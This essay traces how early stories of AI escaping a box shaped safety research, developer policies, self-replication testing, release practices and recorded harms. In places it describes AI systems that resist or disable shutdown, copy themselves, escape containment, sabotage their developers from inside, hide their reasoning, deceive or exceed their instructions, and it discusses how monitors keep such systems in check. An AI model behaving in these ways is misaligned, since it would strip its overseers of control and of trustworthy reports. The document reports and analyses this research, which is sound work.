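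They had some reason to stress this gap because they wanted to fill it, but Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, also found little research and no agreed definitions. They searched the existing papers for key terms and arranged 32 concepts into a common vocabulary. They also accused writers on containment of wanting to delay or ban advanced AI, citing Babcock and colleagues as an example. Babcock and colleagues had in fact wanted containers so that researchers could study new designs safely, so even the few people in the field disagreed about its purpose.

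Babcock and colleagues divided AI containment into seven problems. Besides building the container, researchers would have to work out what an AI might want and be able to do, what information to keep from it, how it might manipulate untrained staff, and what kinds of tripwire could detect dangerous behaviour. They were mainly thinking of AIs being tested in a laboratory. They thought disconnecting such an AI from the internet would not be enough, because it could still falsify its test results or alter its hardware. When they looked up major products for isolating software in a public database of security flaws, they found that every one had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

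They also had a more mundane worry, that an AI researcher might break part of a container's security just to get some work done if the container was too inconvenient. This is closer to what companies later did than anything in the role-play tests, because the machine doesn't have to persuade anyone. But the person who opens the box is still a researcher trying to run an experiment, rather than a company giving customers access.

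The escape stories therefore led to little work on confinement. They probably influenced the few people who took it up, since Babcock and colleagues cite both Yudkowsky and Vinge, but that group was too small to have taken much effort away from other work.

### From boxes to goals

Babcock and colleagues cited Yudkowsky and Vinge as people who doubted that anyone could contain a superintelligence, and they agreed that containment was not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it to test two other kinds of safety, value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, an AI learns what people value and acts on it. A corrigible AI helps its developers find and correct its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to build one correctly the first time.

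If even specialists in confinement saw it as a support for work on an AI's goals, pessimism about boxes could well have led other people to work on goals too. But Yudkowsky's games can't have started his own work on goals, because he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan for giving a machine the right goals, in 2001, the year before he first played the boxed AI. Wiener had already asked for machines with the right purpose in 1960. The games may still have convinced others that goals were the only thing worth working on.

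At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda, which covered how to build an agent that reasons reliably, how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to specify what it should value. None of these questions is about confining a machine. In a passage quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), MIRI argued that a system whose objectives do not fully capture ours will probably end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with what we want. For that reason, it said, researchers should start early on aligning future systems with our interests.

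*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, addressed the problem of mistakes by considering, as Wiener had, a machine with an off switch. Suppose an AI expects to earn 10 points by finishing its job, and its designers award it 4 points for shutting down when somebody presses the switch. It can gain 6 points by disabling the switch. If they award it 15 points instead, it does better by getting somebody to press the switch. If they award it exactly the 10 points it would otherwise have expected, it has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to build one into any new AI it creates. The researchers did not find a complete solution.

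In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tried making the machine unsure of what its owner wants. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. An owner who always judges correctly would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The robot therefore lets the owner decide whether to switch it off. If the owner judges wrongly a fraction *q* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is better than acting at once only if the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time.

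These problems can arise in a sealed laboratory but matter just as much for a robot in a customer's kitchen. If fear of an escape led people to this work, the work is still needed for deployed machines.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) owed even less to the escape picture. Two of its six authors, Amodei and Steinhardt, had questioned MIRI's plans in the 2013 conversation. Their main example is a cleaning robot. It may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or shut its eyes to a mess because it earns its reward when it sees none. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list the paper's five problems:

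- avoiding negative side effects, such as the broken vase
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the job
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people can check only some of its work
- safe exploration, so that a system can try new things without doing damage
- robustness to distributional change, meaning conditions that differ from those in training

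"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, all of which can arise in a machine that people have deliberately put to work. The paper suggests a sandbox as a way to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward. Williams and Yampolskiy mention containment separately from the five problems, as a priority of other researchers.

Some research on goals began partly out of concern about superintelligence but helped companies turn language models into products. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the method suits complex language tasks because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

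Pessimism about boxes may also have been excessive. It was based on what a superintelligence could do, and even Chalmers thought a box might hold weaker systems. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked how a company could get useful work from a model that might be trying to sabotage it. They had GPT-4 write code, used the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 to pick out suspicious answers, and assumed that people would have time to check only a few. The paper revives some of the old work on confinement and applies it to a model that its developer intends to use.

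### What the first grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI Safety Grant Program, the first peer-reviewed grant programme in the field, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that there were more good proposals than Musk's donation could cover.

Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants, and 37 won. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reprints the institute's overview of the winners, which gives eight projects as examples. Three were about learning what people prefer by observing their behaviour. One, at MIRI, was about keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The others dealt with getting AI to explain its decisions, the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons,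 and a new centre for policy research. None of the eight was about confinement, but examples from an announcement may not represent all 37 projects.

Open Philanthropy later sorted some of the grants, mainly by how useful it thought they were. It counted six on policy and strategy. Eight more went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. These figures do not show how much money went to each topic.

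Even so, this was clearly not a programme to build boxes to contain AI. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, complained in its *$11M AI safety research program launched* that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

The grants are poor evidence of why researchers chose their topics. The organisers advised finalists that bids under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had led some strong teams to withdraw, and that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. A year and a half into the projects, it had become more worried that some applicants were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. A professor who already studied how to infer people's preferences could win a grant without changing topic or having any opinion about escape.

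### Research on harm in use

Many people studied the harm that AI causes in use, but often in a different field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces how several groups of AI researchers formed around different fears. AI safety formed around the fear of extinction, and research on fairness around the fear of inequality. A third group, working on robots and other automated systems that interact with people, concentrated on accidents.

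Fairness research had its own origins in data mining and in older concerns about biased computer systems. It grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software used for pretrial detention. By 2021 it had its own conference, while AI safety researchers still met at workshops inside larger conferences. Some researchers were therefore studying harm from systems in use, even if those in AI safety had left that work to others.

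Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this division is harmful. They expect that many researchers would agree that AI safety covers any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In practice, they argue, people often reserve the term for work on catastrophes from future systems, or for work that resembles engineering, and treat research on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This affects what gets priority and whom governments consult.

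Their evidence consists mainly of definitions and mission statements, which show how people describe a field better than how they spend their time. A focus on catastrophe is also different from a focus on escape, because terrorists could cause a catastrophe by using an AI to make a biological weapon, even if the model never left its developer's computers.

By 2021, even people who worked on catastrophic risk no longer agreed on the classic story. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, including some at MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the chance that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios included a single superintelligence taking over, both of the stories in Christiano's 2019 essay, war, and deliberate misuse. Respondents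 disagreed widely and were unsure of their own answers. No scenario was a clear favourite, and many respondents gave considerable probability to causes not on the list.

Clarke and colleagues asked researchers what they feared, which may differ from what they worked on. Their respondents also came from organisations already concerned with the most extreme risks, so the results are weak evidence about researchers elsewhere.

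Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications for the first version of their AI Risk Repository, in 2024, and noted when each would occur. They placed 65% after deployment and only 10% before it. The rest did not fit clearly in either group. People who draw up lists of AI risks evidently do not neglect deployment. But the percentages depend on how finely each list divides its risks, so six kinds of privacy violation count six times as much as a single entry for human extinction. An AI takeover also counts as "after deployment" if the AI was already in use.

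In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The full set came from five leading companies and six American universities and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' papers focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and less and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, and features that persuade or addict users.

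These categories reflect when the work is useful to a developer, which may be long before any harm would occur. A company trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon before releasing it, but the attack it hopes to prevent would come afterwards. Car makers likewise do most of their safety engineering before anyone buys the car, but they also study crashes on real roads. AI companies seem to publish little comparable research.

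### Why paper counts can't settle the cause

The best-known escape stories date from 2014 or earlier, so they do not easily explain a shift in company research between 2020 and 2025. In those years companies began selling chatbots, which gave them a strong commercial reason to test their models and make them behave well. The companies also had reasons not to publish what they learned about their customers.

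Outsiders who want to study harm in use also often can't, because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues recommended giving outside researchers more access to that data. A company might also investigate misuse thoroughly but keep the results private, in which case the work wouldn't appear in a count of papers.

Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who had absorbed the escape stories with similar ones who had not, or from statements people made at the time about why they chose a topic. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter comes close, because it shows how one influential writer linked pessimism about control to work on goals. No comparable evidence shows that such reasoning led companies or universities to neglect bias or misinformation.

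### A biosafety model for a commercial product

A company's safety policy is more direct evidence of its concerns than its papers are, because the policy has to specify the dangers it is meant to address. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) divided catastrophic risks into "deployment" risks, which came from using a model, and "containment" risks, which came from merely possessing one. The company used "deployment" more broadly than usual, to include misuse by its own staff. Its examples of containment risks were that someone might steal a model and use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or that a model might escape during internal use.

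Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous microbes. Models with more dangerous abilities required stricter precautions. Level 1 was for obviously harmless systems, such as a chess program, and the company placed Claude 2 at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act independently. The company had to have containment measures ready before it trained a level 3 model, and deployment measures before anyone used it.

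The comparison with microbes fits storing a model better than selling it. A biosafety laboratory succeeds if nothing gets out, whereas Anthropic meant to release its models once it had met the conditions. Another difference, which the company itself pointed out, is that the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built.

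Even Anthropic's containment measures were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model, whereas the box in the early stories was meant to stop the machine from escaping. The company thought that a level 3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security to steal its own weights, or to survive for long if it did, but that a person who stole the model might use it to cause a catastrophe. It therefore promised to limit employees' access and to make theft difficult for criminals and expensive even for governments.

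Developers also need to notice when a model becomes dangerous during training. Anthropic promised to test for this after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It intended the tests to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning would then still be below the dangerous level at the next test, after a fourfold increase. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one area it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

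The 2023 policy covered harm that a model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The company called "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" important but outside the policy's scope. The policy therefore excluded most of the slower dangers that Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) no longer separates deployment from containment, but it still covers concerns about theft, misuse and internal use.

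| Danger | 2023 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The main subject of the containment measures | Developers should show that theft will not make a catastrophe much more likely |
| Misuse by customers | Experts must try, and fail, to get catastrophic help from a level 3 model | Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 ones |
| Internal use | A model might escape, and staff must log and monitor the use of level 3 models | A trusted system might sabotage the company's work |
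| Self-replication | One of two ways to reach level 3 | Not one of the four main thresholds |
| Precautions that fall behind | Anthropic must pause training | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances |

In Anthropic's account of the new concern about internal use, people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and deceptively. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where they could influence how staff train the next models or distort the evidence about whether those models are safe. These systems resemble the trusted adviser that Good described in 1970 much more than a prisoner under guard. They can do the damage without escaping because the company already uses them in its work.

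This change began before the 2026 rewrite. In notes on a May 2025 revision, the company explained that its scenarios for AI that automates AI research involved AI systems committing sabotage from inside, and generally did not depend on anyone stealing a model.

Anthropic now plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for misconduct by people and models. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. That judgement does not cover customers who intend harm. The company still uses sandboxes, along with monitoring and reviews of the code that models write.

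Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause training even if other developers continue. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company rewrote its policy mainly because of a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on every leading developer. If one stopped while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat strict rules for AI, and Anthropic now gives a version of his argument as a reason for changing its own rules. It still promises to delay in some situations, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe.

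The company can also pause without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Such a pause keeps new models away from the public but does not by itself stop a company from using them internally, where Anthropic's August report places more of the danger from misaligned models.

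### Can a model copy itself?

An AI that escaped permanently would need computers to run on and a way to avoid removal. Self-replication tests measure whether a model has the skills for this, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of the early escape stories.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, and allowed the model about $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The company deliberately made this rule easy to satisfy, reasoning that developers could probably make an occasional success much more reliable. A model that succeeds on one in ten attempts has about a 65% chance of passing a task, and one that succeeds on one in twenty has about a 40% chance. The company also assumed in its tests that nobody would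 step in to stop the model.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter protection. Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at that level required level 3 precautions. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company had described the original tasks as placeholders from the start, and a model that can copy itself under test conditions is not necessarily hard to shut down. These are reasons to doubt that Anthropic was relaxing a rule before its models reached it, as a sceptic could suspect.

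Other researchers have tested the steps of an escape separately. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two models with open weights had made separate running copies of themselves, one in half of its trials and the other in 90%. Both models ran on computers that already held their weights, so the trials did not test the hardest step, which is getting the weights out of the lab.

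In April 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that cover getting money and computers, copying weights, starting a new copy and keeping it running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, which takes a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed the same threshold in nine groups. The models still had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

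By the end of 2025, the institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% that year. Models have become much more capable since then, so these results are best read as a minimum for the best models today.

A model that usually succeeds at each step of an escape may still rarely complete all of them. If it had a 60% chance at each of five necessary steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Ten full attempts would give it a roughly 55% chance of at least one success, but only if nobody reacted to the failures.

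Deployment changes which of these steps matter. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can start another copy, so the model can spread without stealing anything. An agent with access to a customer's email and bank account already has some of the resources that an escaped model would have to find for itself.

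## How AI models have been released since 2019

In 2019 OpenAI decided that its language model GPT-2 was too risky to publish in full. The model only predicted the next word of a text, so it could not have escaped. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam.

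### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI turned this into a procedure called *staged release*, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each. The second version had 345 million parameters. OpenAI judged that many others could already train something similar, so there was less reason to withhold it. A version about half the full size followed in August, and the complete model in November.

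*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered staged release worth repeating. Finding no misuse is weak evidence that the stages helped. If the model was fairly harmless, OpenAI would have found no misuse even after publishing it all at once, and anyone who misused a downloaded copy had no reason to say so.

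In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out the contrast between withholding GPT-2 for fear of misuse and selling its successor to businesses. OpenAI answered that it could restrict an API to approved customers and uses. It also argued that the largest models were too expensive for most organisations to run, so an API would be more useful to smaller businesses than the weights.

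Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked how risky it was, who would use it and how open-ended it was. The company thought applications that produced large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. It considered applications safer if they kept to one topic, limited the length of the text or had a person check the text.

In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an open-ended application where anyone with an account could type whatever they liked. OpenAI called it a free research preview and said it wanted users' feedback to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. By then the company had trained its models to refuse some requests, so it relied less on vetting customers and more on the model's behaviour.

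### Leaked weights and the first agents

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said these limits were meant to prevent misuse. About a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. The weights became public without the model escaping or Meta choosing to publish them. Meta had tried to share them with many people while keeping them from everyone else, which can fail if a single recipient passes them on.

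The following month, OpenAI began letting some users connect ChatGPT to outside services, including a web browser. It said it would widen access gradually to study how people used these connections. Within days, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a program that called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, feeding each result back in so the model could use tools to pursue a goal. Soares and Yudkowsky observe on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that smaller developers habitually connect new models to every tool they can find. So even when an AI company launches a model cautiously, its customers can turn it into an agent.

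### The spread of open weights

Meta published Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for anyone to download in July 2023. The timeline in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), continues with models from the French company Mistral, then a growing number from China, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, after five years of selling its flagship language models only as a service.

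Developers have different reasons for giving away such expensive models. Nathan Lambert, who builds and favours open models, lists commercial strategy first. A company that earns money elsewhere can benefit if AI models become cheap, because its own products then cost less to run or attract more customers. Other supporters want scientists to be able to study the models, or do not want a few companies to control a powerful technology. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that companies also published weights to build their brands, recruit staff and attract outside developers.

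Open-weight models are now close behind the best models that companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on one index of test results and found, for each open model, the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

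The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on November 4, when its weights became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the lag by the length of tasks models can complete, and put it at about four months. Neither figure includes models that companies keep to themselves.

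### Agents with a wallet

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots for subscribers paying $100 a month. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz 2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the launch was limited because the agents needed a lot of computing power, and because starting small would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. When OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 plan in December, it said early users had helped make the agents more reliable. By then it also had a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which Forlini reports costs about a seventh as much to run as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

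In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, mainly because it feared misuse. With Dots, computing costs strongly affected how fast access grew, so wider access is not by itself a sign that the company had settled the safety questions.

OpenAI's agent Dots can sign in to websites with a customer's stored passwords, and US customers on the $20 plan can now approve purchases inside ChatGPT. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games, Meta would gain by letting its agent act in the outside world.

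### What a developer can do after release

When a customer uses a model through an API, the request goes first to computers the developer controls. The developer can check which account sent it, how much that customer has used the model and whether the request looks dangerous, then refuse it or send it to a more restricted model. A filter can also block the model's answer. The developer can keep a record and look for patterns across requests, since somebody planning an attack may ask for each step separately. If the developer finds a serious problem with the model itself, it can replace the model for everyone or withdraw it.

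None of this works on weights that somebody has already downloaded.

| Action | Model behind an API | Copy of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can record and search requests | The developer receives no requests |
| Filter | The developer can block requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides |
| Limit | The developer can refuse customers or cap their use | The developer can only set licence terms |
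| Update | Customers get the new version | The owner of the copy can ignore it |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps working |

Licences give the publisher some legal power. Lambert's examples include bans on certain uses and a requirement to sign a separate agreement once revenue from the model passes a threshold. Few of these terms have been tested in court, and criminals are unlikely to obey them. But a company that runs an open model for its own customers can still monitor and filter their use. This matters for the largest models, which few people can run at home. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

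The publisher of open weights therefore has to do its safety work before release. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI recommended testing how dangerous a model becomes after someone deliberately retrains it. If the risk was severe, OpenAI thought the remaining option might be to strengthen society's defenses, for instance by having companies that make DNA screen their orders.

As an example of API control helping, OpenAI described how it worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. But hackers who lose an account can switch to an open model, and switching gives up less capability when the best open model is only about three months behind the best closed models.

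Control through an API can also interfere with customers' work, which leads to complaints. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might misclassify legitimate work as an attack and block it. The same week, Anthropic loosened safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models after customers objected to frequent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, and now offered a way to monitor without storing it. Anthropic may have been correcting filters that were too strict, but the episode shows that a developer can keep full technical control and still face commercial pressure to use less of it.

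The number of users also makes monitoring harder. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Altman's figures in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, about 45 million people would have to read around the clock to keep up. Only software can check most of this text, and people look at the small fraction it flags.

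Withdrawal is also less effective for agents, because it can't undo actions they have already taken. The owner of a dot can watch its work and stop a task, and OpenAI can shut down the service, but neither can take back an email the dot has already sent.

### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI calls its general approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing more capable systems step by step. It argues that a laboratory can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so a developer has to learn from real use. Gradual release also gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust while the systems are still fairly weak. They wouldn't get that time if a company kept everything secret until it had something extraordinary.

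The argument is reasonable if problems show up early and people can fix them before the next step. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit that description fairly well. But in Bostrom's treacherous turn, developers could learn little about the next step from good behaviour at each one. Even without a treacherous turn, experience with weaker models that show their reasoning may not prepare anyone to supervise models that conceal it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

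The public also isn't learning from the most advanced systems. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If that gap keeps growing, the gradual progress customers see will no longer match the progress inside the companies.

Another question is who should decide when the next step is safe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for cancelling a model but argued that a private company should not have made that decision. Competition strengthens this objection. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Marks resigned in protest and so is not a neutral witness, but Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its own promise to pause.

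The objections show that a release counts as an experiment only if someone can stop it when the results are bad. Keeping models secret also has drawbacks, and the objections don't establish that it would be safer.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

In 2026 companies began to hold back more of their work. TheBlaze reported that Anthropic considered one Claude model too dangerous for the public and limited it to a group that included Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and producing data, and that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell, so an unreleased model was not necessarily considered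 dangerous.

OpenAI's reasons were more clearly about safety. That same month it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". It also paused some other work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would release the model anyway, at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

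In 2024 OpenAI told the US government that it would not even train a model with critical risk unless safeguards could bring the risk down to "medium". By August 2026 it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, while also applying it. Limiting who could use the hacking abilities may have lowered the risk enough to meet the old standard.

Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In alignment tests, the model had been more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to get a task done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that the company still launched Dots less than a day after news of the cancellation, running on the older GPT-6 Astra.

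By November some employees wanted to go further. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products made with their help. Mills does not name the sources or say how many employees agreed with them. Still, six days later Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models.

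An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers and makes it harder for rivals to copy the model by distillation, but the company's own staff may still use it, as they do with Model 2. The most powerful models are then back inside a laboratory where outsiders can't examine them, which is closer to the early stories than how OpenAI handled GPT-2 or GPT-3.

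### Sotala's reasons against the record

Sotala's list of reasons for releasing an AI, most of which he published in 2016, can now be compared with what companies did.

| Reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| Profit | OpenAI gave it as its first reason for the GPT-3 API |
| Competition between companies | Common throughout, and Anthropic cited it when it changed its policy |
| Military pressure | A supplier that refused lost business to a rival |
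| Startups taking risks that large companies avoid | Partly: young companies led, but Meta and Amazon also released powerful models |
| Belief that the AI is safe or too weak to do harm | OpenAI's reason for publishing all of GPT-2 |
| Belief that the AI deserves freedom | No known major release |
| Desperation | No known major release |

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. The case fits Sotala's expectation that if one organisation held back, another would go ahead.

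He was right about the main forces, and the two reasons that never came up were the most dramatic. People who argue for open weights do appeal to freedom, but they mean the freedom of users, not of the AI.

Sotala did not foresee that developers would present release as a safety measure. OpenAI argued that an API was safer than open weights and that public use of models would teach people how to control them. His list also left out publishing a model to strengthen another business, a motive that helps explain why companies give away weights that are very expensive to produce.

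He also wrote as though a developer either confines an AI or lets it out. Since 2019, companies have mostly given partial access to their models by releasing smaller versions, approving certain customers and offering different price tiers. Astra, for example, was on sale to the public in September 2026 while its strongest hacking abilities were still restricted.

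## Harms recorded from released models

The recorded harms from models that companies released on purpose are more varied than those OpenAI feared when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. Five kinds, none of which requires an AI to escape, are documented well enough to ask who predicted them: crime, emotional reliance, false information, agents misled by text they read, and open weights that nobody can withdraw.

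### Crime and cyberattack

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about software that lets an AI model carry out an attack as an agent. Security specialists designed it to test an organisation's own defences. Attackers now run it on cheap open models, or on closed models through illegally resold access.

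*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that AI programs used in attacks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and for now they are noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC said good security practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen.

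Companies in Japan have to report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the privacy regulator's totals, which were fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October.

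These figures do not show how many of the breaches involved AI. *Double Trouble* first states that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but later says only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches, and it gives no count. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so there may have been far fewer than 830 attacks. But the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

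AI's role in a harm is easier to establish when the model runs on its developer's computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could estimate from its records that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, and it could close the hackers' accounts.

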